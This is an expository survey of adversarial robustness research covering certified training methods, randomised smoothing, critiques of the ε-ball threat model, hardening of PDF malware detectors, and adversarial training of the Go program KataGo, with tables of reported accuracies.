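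The numbers come from Bunzel's tables rather than his figure captions, several of which contradict the tables. For example, according to one caption, no CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy above 64%.

A typical matched ordinary network on CIFAR-10 has 96% accuracy, so it misclassifies four in every 100 images. A network whose accuracy is 7.59 points lower misclassifies nearly three times as many. If attacks are rare, the extra mistakes on ordinary inputs could easily do more harm than the attacks.

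About half of the matches are approximate, because Bunzel used the figure for a related network when he couldn't find a published one for an ordinary network of the same design. With only the matches he counts as exact, the average gap is 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, 4.04 for CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm and 13.96 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 average comes from ten networks. He counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, although some of those robust networks have modified designs.

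The approximate matches can also understate how much accuracy on unaltered images a network loses when it is made robust. The best network for Euclidean attacks is a WideResNet-70-16, but Bunzel compares it with the published accuracy of an older and much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The robust network is 0.17 points more accurate. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 with the same training data and modern methods would probably beat the published figure, so the small lead is weak evidence that robustness didn't reduce accuracy.

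The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate on clean images. The average robust network is 12.0 points behind it, but the ten most robust networks are only 5.9 points behind, which fits the view that better data and training reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where the ten most robust networks are 13.1 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

The newest networks in Bunzel's survey date from 2024, so it covers the leaderboard but not everything published since. The 2026 results from Wang and colleagues and from Gonçalves and colleagues fall short of its records, reaching only 47% to 48% under AutoAttack in comparisons on ResNet-18. Each group tested a new method on a small network without hundreds of millions of generated images. Their results also suggest that changes of method alone have achieved little. Nearly all the improvement from 44%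 to 75% came from experiments that combined better methods with much more data and compute.

### Larger budgets and other norms

A benchmark score applies to only one attack budget. In Ding and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy fell steeply when the budget doubled. Croce and Hein found a similar drop in JEM-10, a randomised defence. Its robust accuracy was 48.0% at 4/255 but only 9.9% at 8/255, whereas its developers had claimed 72.6% and 47.6%, respectively. An attacker willing to make a slightly more visible change can therefore defeat many networks that score well at the official budget.

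Robustness in one norm also guarantees little in another. A CIFAR-10 network that resists every maximum-norm change up to 8/255, or 0.031, is guaranteed to resist Euclidean changes only up to 0.031, because an attacker can put the whole change into one feature. The Euclidean benchmark allows changes up to 0.5, 16 times as large. Conversely, because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, resistance to Euclidean changes up to 0.5 guarantees resistance to maximum-norm changes only up to 0.5/√3072 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. A network may do better than these guarantees, but training in the other norm gives no reason to rely on it.

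The difference is even larger for attacks that change a few pixels a lot. On MNIST, an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3 can shift all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, for a total change of 235 in the Manhattan norm, but can't turn a single white pixel black, which is a total change of only 1.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with this difference in mind. It compares PGD with EAD, an attack that accounts for the Manhattan size of the change. Both attacks create altered digits using one or three undefended networks with the same design, and the paper checks whether those digits also fool the defended network. Mądry and colleagues did not train for attackers who can change individual pixels by more than 0.3, so a successful attack of this kind would show the limits of the budget without contradicting their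 89%.

Some defenders train against several norms at once, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes. But many changes that leave an image recognisable are large in every norm. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on such changes, including geometric patterns laid over the picture, altered objects and artistic versions of the same subject. The attacks used no knowledge of the model and had no size limit.

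Across these models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a rate 13.4 points lower. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the 3.2-point difference probably includes some of the effect of size.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric patterns, much as adversarial training uses attacked images. The training helped against patterns with new shapes but not against patterns in new colours. Six people who labelled images covered with one of the most effective patterns averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level of opacity.

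## Training classifiers whose margin can be proved

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarial example that PGD missed on a small digit classifier, with a maximum-norm ε of 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts could not change the label of a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search within the same ε found an image that the network labels a 2.

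Certified training approximates the margin constraint from the opposite side. For any training point,

loss at the attacked input ≤ largest loss in the ball ≤ loss computed from proven bounds on the scores.

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the perturbation ball, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks it finds, which is only a lower bound. If the certified bounds rule out every wrong label for an input, no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. But this condition is stronger than the margin constraint, so certified training also penalises networks that are robust but hard to prove robust.

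### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every number inside the network, one layer at a time. With a maximum-norm budget, each input feature starts with the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. After that, there are two rules:

- **Linear layer with weights W and offsets b.** If the incoming ranges have centres μ and half-widths r, the outgoing ranges have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
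- **ReLU.** Apply the ReLU to both ends of each range.

For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1, and its inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.3 and half-widths of 0.1, then its own range has centre 0.7 and half-width 0.3, so it runs from 0.4 to 1.0. At the output, the defender compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class's score is still higher, the network gives every input in the ball the right label. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

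The range for a single unit is exact after one linear layer. Errors enter when a later layer combines several units, because separate ranges don't record how the units move together. Consider the score

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.5

on the ball from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5, where a positive score means plus. The first ReLU has the range 1.5 to 2.5 and the second has the range 0.5 to 1.5. The lowest possible difference between two numbers in those ranges is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and the highest is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. After subtracting 0.5, IBP gives f a range from −0.5 to 1.5. The true value is 0.5 everywhere in the ball, since (x + 1) − x = 1. To get −0.5, x would have to be 0.5 in the first ReLU and 1.5 in the second. The prediction is perfectly robust, but IBP can't certify it.

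Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by bounding the difference between two class scores directly, instead of bounding each score separately. For example, if a hidden unit h ranges from 0 to 1 and the scores are 3h + 1 and 3h, their separate ranges of 1 to 4 and 0 to 3 overlap, even though the first score is always higher by 1.

Training removes much of the remaining looseness in the intervals. Gowal and colleagues compute the loss on the worst-case scores, mix it with the ordinary loss, and raise ε slowly from zero. The network learns weights that keep the intervals fairly tight. In 2018 this method raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%, ahead of methods with much more sophisticated bounds.

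### Convex relaxations

One of those methods comes from Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They keep the relations between units and approximate only the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU has input a, which lies between l and u, and output z. If l is negative and u is positive, they replace the bent line z = ReLU(a) with the triangle

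z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the range and needs no approximation. Both ReLUs in the last example have positive ranges, so the relaxation gives exactly 0.5 and certifies the prediction.

The relaxation is not always exact. For the score 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), with x from −1 to 1, the true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.9. The relaxation gives −0.15, which is much closer but still negative, so it cannot certify the classification.

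Finding the lowest score under these conditions means solving a linear programme, which would take too long to do for every image and every wrong class. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual, a related maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They show that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. On MNIST, they trained a network with a proven error rate below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

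The same check can detect attacks after training. Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away, and the label changes. The ball of radius ε around x′ contains x, which has a different label, so no valid method can certify x′. A detector that flags every uncertified input therefore catches all such attacks, but it also flags some ordinary inputs.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with IBP often beats training with DeepZ and CROWN, even though those two methods give tighter bounds and so penalise fewer robust predictions. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), earlier work traced this to the shape of the training loss. Tighter relaxations can produce a loss with jumps and many local minima, which is hard to minimise with gradient descent.

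In CROWN, for example, a jump can arise because a single line replaces the lower two sides of the triangle. The line is z ≥ 0 if −l is larger than u, and z ≥ a if u is larger. If a ReLU's input range changes from (−1, 0.99) to (−1, 1.01), the lower bound on its output drops from 0 to −1. IBP's bounds have no such switch. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes smoothing the loss so that tight relaxations can be used in training.

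### Exact verification of a trained network

The final proof can use different bounds from those used in training. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that every point in the ball gets the same label or finds a counterexample. Modern verifiers use branch and bound. They pick a ReLU whose state is undecided, consider "on" and "off" as separate cases, and compute bounds for each. They split a case again only if its bound is too weak.

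In the second example, one split, on the sign of x + 0.5, is enough to complete the proof. If x + 0.5 is negative, both ReLUs output zero and the score is 0.6. If x + 0.5 is positive, the second ReLU equals x + 0.5 exactly, and the relaxation now gives the true minimum of 0.1. The score is therefore positive in both cases.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so testers set a time limit and count unresolved images as failures. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed the verifier αβ-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. At 2/255, checking their best CIFAR-10 networks from one training method alone took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

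Whether a verifier can certify a network depends more on how the network was trained than on the time limit. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran the same kind of verifier on adversarially trained networks. It could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, even on a CIFAR-10 network with 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. That network may well be robust on most images, but this method cannot prove it.

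### Combining attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds alone lowers clean accuracy a great deal, so most recent methods combine the bounds with attacks:

- **SABR** runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the attacked input instead of the full ε-ball.
- **TAPS** uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- **MTL-IBP** minimises a weighted average, (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

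For example, with an attack loss of 0.5, an IBP loss of 4 and α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.535. This is no longer an upper bound on the largest loss in the ball, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The verifier has to prove that after training. The small weight on the IBP loss is meant to keep the network easy to verify.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack loss with one based on a "teacher" network, which they first train against PGD. They then train a second network so that its probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the original. The IBP loss is added to this matching loss. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap between two classes' scores. If the teacher gives the classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the ideal gap is ln 8, or about 2.1, whereas the usual loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

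As Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the IBP loss, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bounds became too loose.

Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which makes the second network copy the teacher's internal signals. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-DIST had 59.8%. But CC-DIST's published figure is 64.6%, and they accept that more tuning might narrow the gap.

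### Certified accuracy in the maximum norm

The table gives some of the best recent results as percentages. Kaulen and colleagues obtained the "retuned" figures by searching automatically for better training settings. The other figures are from Melis and colleagues' comparison. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images.

| Data set and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
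|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP, retuned | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 82.0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 |
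| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8 | 30.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 28.2 |

Combining attacks with bounds clearly beats plain IBP at a budget of 2/255 but hardly helps at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled. The best ReLU network in the table is less than four points above the 2018 result. SortNet does better with an older, specialised design that limits how fast its scores can change.

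Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but they compared AD-CERT with earlier MTL-IBP results. Kaulen and colleagues published a retuned version of MTL-IBP the same month, and its accuracy is 2.5 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT leads retuned MTL-IBP by about half a point, which is about as much as Kaulen and colleagues' results varied between repeated training runs.

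Many of these figures are probably also too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings using separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method produced worse combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

At the same norm and budget of 8/255, the record accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.3%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. That record is an upper estimate for a very large network trained on hundreds of millions of images, whereas the certified figure is a lower estimate for much smaller networks. Melis and colleagues' teacher networks allow a closer comparison because they have the same seven-layer design as the certified networks.

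| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | none of 10 images |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| PGD-trained teacher | 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | none of 10 images |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The true share of images on which the AD-CERT network is robust at 8/255 lies between 35.8% and 36.7%. Getting bounds this tight lowers clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only five.

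### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds and exact verifiers don't scale to the largest networks. Randomised smoothing does, because it uses only the network's outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and returns the label that f gives most often to these noisy copies of x.

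If the most common label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g returns the same label for every Euclidean change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With only two classes, the formula reduces to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and f assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the plus class, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.64.

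Suppose the attacker moves x by a distance t, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. Of all the base classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud as plus, the one that loses the most plus votes is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the move. The boundary starts 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. Moving the cloud towards it reduces the share of plus votes to Φ(1.28 − t/σ), which stays above one half until t reaches 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

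The noise has to be far larger than the attack. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 features, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, while the certified radius may be only 0.64. The method works because little of the noise falls along the one direction the attacker chooses.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still mislabel x after a tiny change, so a defender who certifies g but deploys f gets no protection from the certificate. The defender also cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it by sampling. If f labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies plus, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.890. Using this lower bound instead of 0.9 reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.61. Even if f labelled all 100,000 copies in a larger sample plus, the same confidence level would limit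 the radius to 3.8σ. At 99.9% confidence per image, the defender could expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 test images.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a budget of 1, the best noise level gave 37% certified and 57% clean accuracy. More noise can certify larger radii, but it also hides image details that the base classifier f uses.

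*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that an ordinary network is a poor base classifier because it wasn't trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues' approach can be combined with such training. Denoised smoothing instead puts a noise-removing model in front of an existing classifier. The classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

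Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level σ separately for each input. An attacker could then change the input so that the defender picks a different σ, which would break the proof. To prevent this, they also smooth the model that picks σ and certify a radius within which its choice stays the same. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's own. The chances of error add up, so if each certificate has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, the combined chance is at most 0.1%.

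On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher than earlier input-dependent methods at Euclidean budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%. Classifying an image with their method takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

### Networks with a limited slope

A defender can get Euclidean certificates without sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the gap between the top two scores is 0.3 and can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance, no input change shorter than 0.3 can flip the label.

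The usual way to find such a limit is to multiply the limits for all the layers, but small errors compound. If the limit for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too high, the product is about 58 times too high. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds almost the whole network from operations that preserve Euclidean distance. The network uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, and shifts signals between neighbouring positions in the image. For the nonlinear step, it takes the absolute value of some signals, which never increases a distance.

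All the figures below use the Euclidean norm. The accuracies are percentages.

| Data set | Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, no extra images | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
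| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57 | 37 |

The ImageNet networks have two billion weights, and certified accuracy was still rising with size. But an earlier network with 86 million weights had reached 40.7% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 with the help of generated images. At ε = 1, randomised smoothing had achieved much higher certified accuracy seven years earlier, although its certificates hold only with a stated confidence and each takes many passes through the network.

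None of these results can be compared directly with the attack-based records, which use a different norm or budget.

### What a certificate leaves out

A budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 levels each. Brightening the whole image by one level exceeds this budget. A certificate covers rotating the picture or placing an object in it only if the change is small enough in the chosen norm.

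A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. It shows only that the classifier gives the same label to every input in the ball, and that label may be wrong. Testers can check for this because they know the correct labels, which a defender doesn't have once the classifier is in use.

Many inputs have no certificate. Of every 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the AD-CERT network for 8/255 mislabels 463 without any attack. AutoAttack changes the labels of another 170, and the verifier certifies 358. The remaining nine are unresolved. An alarm that rejects every uncertified input would reject those 170 images even when they are unaltered.

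## Tests on malware detectors, Go programs and language models

The proofs in the last section cover changes up to a fixed size, but few real attackers have a reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a product or service whose attackers need a change that nobody can notice, and found no convincing example. The attackers they did find have other constraints:

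| Attacker | What the input has to do |
|---|---|
| Pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Show the match well enough for people to enjoy it |
| Banned visitor passing a face-recognition camera and security guards | Look like a real, uncovered face |
| Spammer | Carry the advertisement |
| Malware author | Do its damage when it runs |
| Thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Unlock the phone, with nobody watching |

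In some of these cases, there is no original input to measure a distance from. A spammer, for example, can write the message from scratch.

Attackers can also use cruder methods than small changes. Papers often motivate the ε-ball with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could just knock the sign over, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The crudest attack on a classifier is to submit unmodified inputs until it gets one wrong, and robust training often makes this easier. The average robust network on the public leaderboard misclassifies about 1 in 8 random CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1 in 20 for the matching ordinary networks.

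In the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with this last point. He argues that the defender should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose the classifier that does best on that mix of clean and attacked inputs. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. With the leaderboard averages for CIFAR-10 (87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy), the threshold is about 12%, assuming that the undefended network mislabels every attacked image and that all mistakes are equally bad.

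Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which has a robust accuracy of about 89%. They altered only the background of each image, keeping the digit easy to read, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single random line across the image was often enough to cause a mistake, and the median number of tries needed was six. These changes are far larger than those the network was trained to resist, but they show that the 89% figure is a poor guide to how it performs against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

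### The ball as a minimal test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, who include Goodfellow and Mądry, accept in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the ε-ball is a very limited description of real attackers, but defend it as a minimal test. A classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, and because the ball has an exact definition, researchers can check each other's claims. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues say the solutions haven't carried over, because the best ones train directly on the ball and don't seem to help with other kinds of change.

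The argument for a minimal test is sound if a real attacker can make every change in the ball. Attackers usually can with digital images, since anyone who can redraw the background can also shift each pixel by a few brightness levels. They often can't with software, because many small changes to a detector's features correspond to a program that no longer works, or to no program at all. A detector could therefore fail inside the ball and still catch every working attack. Carlini and colleagues say that the right measure of change depends on the task, and that for malware it matters whether the altered program still does its job.

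Even for images, the test can only rule classifiers out. To find out whether adversarial training helps against an attacker with different constraints, we have to train and test under those constraints.

### Adversarial boosting

A modest step away from the usual norms is to count how many features the attacker changes and ignore how much each one changes. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained a tree ensemble against attacks of this kind. Boosting builds an ensemble one tree at a time and chooses each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. Adversarial boosting adds an attack to every round:

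1. For each training image, search for an altered version that differs in at most 28 pixels and gets the lowest possible score for the correct class.
2. Add these altered images, with their original labels, to the original training set.
3. Fit the next tree to the enlarged set, then replace the altered images with new ones in the next round.

The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Kantchelian and colleagues limited the changes to 28 of an image's 784 pixels because that is too few to make a 2 look like a 6.

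A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so PGD doesn't work on it. Trying every possible change to every pixel and rerunning all the trees each time would be very slow. Kantchelian and colleagues' search instead goes through each tree once and lists the endpoints that a change to a single pixel can reach. It then adds up the effects across all the trees, makes the most harmful change, and repeats. The search was fast enough to produce more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds, although the training set never held more than 24,000 images at a time.

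Each round of refitting adds one tree and leaves all the earlier ones in place, so the ensemble can keep what it learned from altered images that the defender has since discarded.

Kantchelian and colleagues evaluated the finished ensemble on 100 test images that every model in their comparison labelled correctly. For each image, they used an exact solver to find the smallest change that would flip the label. The solver treats every test in every tree as a yes-or-no unknown. Ordinary boosted trees had been among the easiest models to evade. After adversarial boosting, the attacker had to change more pixels than for any other model, including the previous best, an SVM with a curved boundary. But when the size of the change was measured in the Manhattan, Euclidean or maximum norm, the hardened ensemble was significantly easier to evade than the ordinary one.

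The solver could not finish on the hardened ensemble, even after a day on a single image, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest change it had found after an hour. The true minimum could be smaller but not larger. The margins in the three norms are therefore at least as bad as reported, and the improvement in the number of pixels may be overstated.

A toy example shows how one measure can improve while the others get worse. Suppose three pixels are 0 in every image of a 2 and 1 in every image of a 6. For each of two possible rules, the table gives the smallest change that makes the rule label a 2 as a 6.

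| Rule for answering "6" | Pixels changed | Manhattan | Euclidean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first pixel is above 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least two of the three pixels are above 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The second rule is better against an attacker who may change one pixel by any amount. Such an attacker can turn a black pixel white, so the training does not push the ensemble's threshold from 0.1 back to 0.5.

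Adversarial boosting did not reduce clean accuracy. Its error rate was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary ensemble, a difference of only one image in a test set of 1,990. But Kantchelian and colleagues had to use deeper trees to get an acceptable error rate, and they tuned all the models on the test set.

### Training PDF detectors on features or on working files

Counting features still treats every combination of features as possible. For malware, an attacker needs a file that exists and still works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDF files. They used a version of RAD, the retraining loop that keeps every example, with two kinds of attack:

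- **Feature changes.** The attack edits the detector's list of features directly. It minimises the detector's score plus a penalty on the squared distance from the original list, and never checks whether a file with those features could exist.
- **Working files.** An existing attack program, EvadeML, alters real malicious PDFs. It tries many variants over up to 20 generations and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to confirm that they are still malicious.

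Tong and colleagues also tried a refinement of the first method, in which the attack may edit any feature except the conserved ones. A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change by itself without breaking the malicious function. One example is the part of the file's structure that leads to the script that launches the attack. Their automatic procedure found only a few conserved features in each detector, such as 8 out of 6,087 in one of them.

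After training, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML again on each detector, starting from 100 malicious files not used for retraining. The table gives the percentage of these files that EvadeML could not get past the detector. SL2013 and Hidost examine how the objects in a file are linked, while PDFRate examines the file's contents and details such as its size and author. They tested PDFRate with its usual numerical features and with each feature reduced to yes or no.

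| Detector | No retraining | Feature changes | Feature changes, conserved features fixed | Working files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

For the two detectors based on structure, training on feature changes helped a lot but left a large gap. This is probably because the attack could erase features that a malicious file needs in order to work, so the detector had to learn to recognise malicious files without some of its best evidence. Holding a few conserved features fixed closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. With only 100 test files, the differences of two to four points in the table could easily be due to chance.

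The yes-or-no version of PDFRate resisted EvadeML without retraining, though it uses the same 135 features as the numerical version. As with the rounding step for MNIST digits, the form of the features can matter more than the training method.

One detector built by Tong and colleagues is an exception to the argument that the ball is a minimal test. Its single yes-or-no feature records whether a file contains JavaScript. It has the smallest possible margin in feature space, since one change always flips the label, but EvadeML failed to evade it. Even without an attack, the detector flagged 4% of the harmless files and missed 14% of the malicious ones, so it would make a poor product. It may also have been safe only from EvadeML, since other attacks defeated detectors that used only conserved features.

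### New attacks on the retrained detectors

Training on working files looked best in tests against EvadeML, the same attack used to train the detectors. When Tong and colleagues tried other attacks, the ranking reversed.

MalGAN, for example, uses a neural network that learns which features to add to a malicious file. In most cases it had a 100% success rate against the detectors trained on EvadeML's files, but it never evaded those trained on feature changes with the conserved features fixed. A stronger version of an older attack that imitates harmless files also evaded numerical PDFRate in most cases when the detector was trained on EvadeML's files, but it did not evade the versions trained on feature changes.

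Another attack exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software reads files to disguise the conserved features. Detectors that used only those features caught none of the files. The file-trained version of numerical PDFRate caught 30%, while the version trained on feature changes caught 100%. Yes-or-no PDFRate, trained with the conserved features fixed, caught 98%, so it did not depend on those features alone.

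EvadeML produces files in a distinctive way, so a detector can learn to recognise them without learning much about evasion in general. Mądry and colleagues' networks similarly learned to recognise the one-step attack's output when trained against that attack. The search through feature changes is less realistic than EvadeML, but it covers a much wider variety of evasions.

The detectors with conserved features fixed therefore held up well against several attacks not used in their training. But an attack that hides malicious code in harmless files remained a problem for SL2013 and Hidost, and Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to harden. MalGAN also produces lists of features rather than real PDFs, although it should be possible to add the corresponding objects to a file. Tong and colleagues did not design a new attack specifically against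 the best detectors.

Training on feature changes also made the detectors noticeably worse at catching ordinary malware when Tong and colleagues set them to raise very few false alarms. A scanner has to operate this way if most of the files it checks are harmless. Keeping the conserved features fixed avoided much of this decline.

### Repeated adversarial training in Go

In the board game Go, the attacker can make any legal move, so there is no original input and no ε. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it should be one of the easier settings for building a robust program. The best programs play far better than people, and the attacker has few options on each turn. Go is also zero-sum, so a program does not have to give up ordinary strength to become robust, as an image classifier might.

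The Go tests used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and at 64 visits KataGo already plays above human level.

In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, even though amateur players could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring, a "cyclic" trap that people easily learn to avoid. The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the moves KataGo's network would suggest but not to the network's weights.

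KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked positions with such rings. The updated program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it, which won most of their games. One of them used a completely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computation as training the program it beat.

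Tseng and colleagues then trained the victim and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until the victim's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new victim. The victim played 18% of its games in each round against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its playing ability. The training data also included games from all the earlier rounds.

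The victim learned every lesson it was given. With enough search, it beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and the final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. But it didn't hold up against new ones:

| Defended program | Adversary trained afterwards | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gives-away-stones trick | 512 | 91% |
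| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round victim | New cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round victim | New cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

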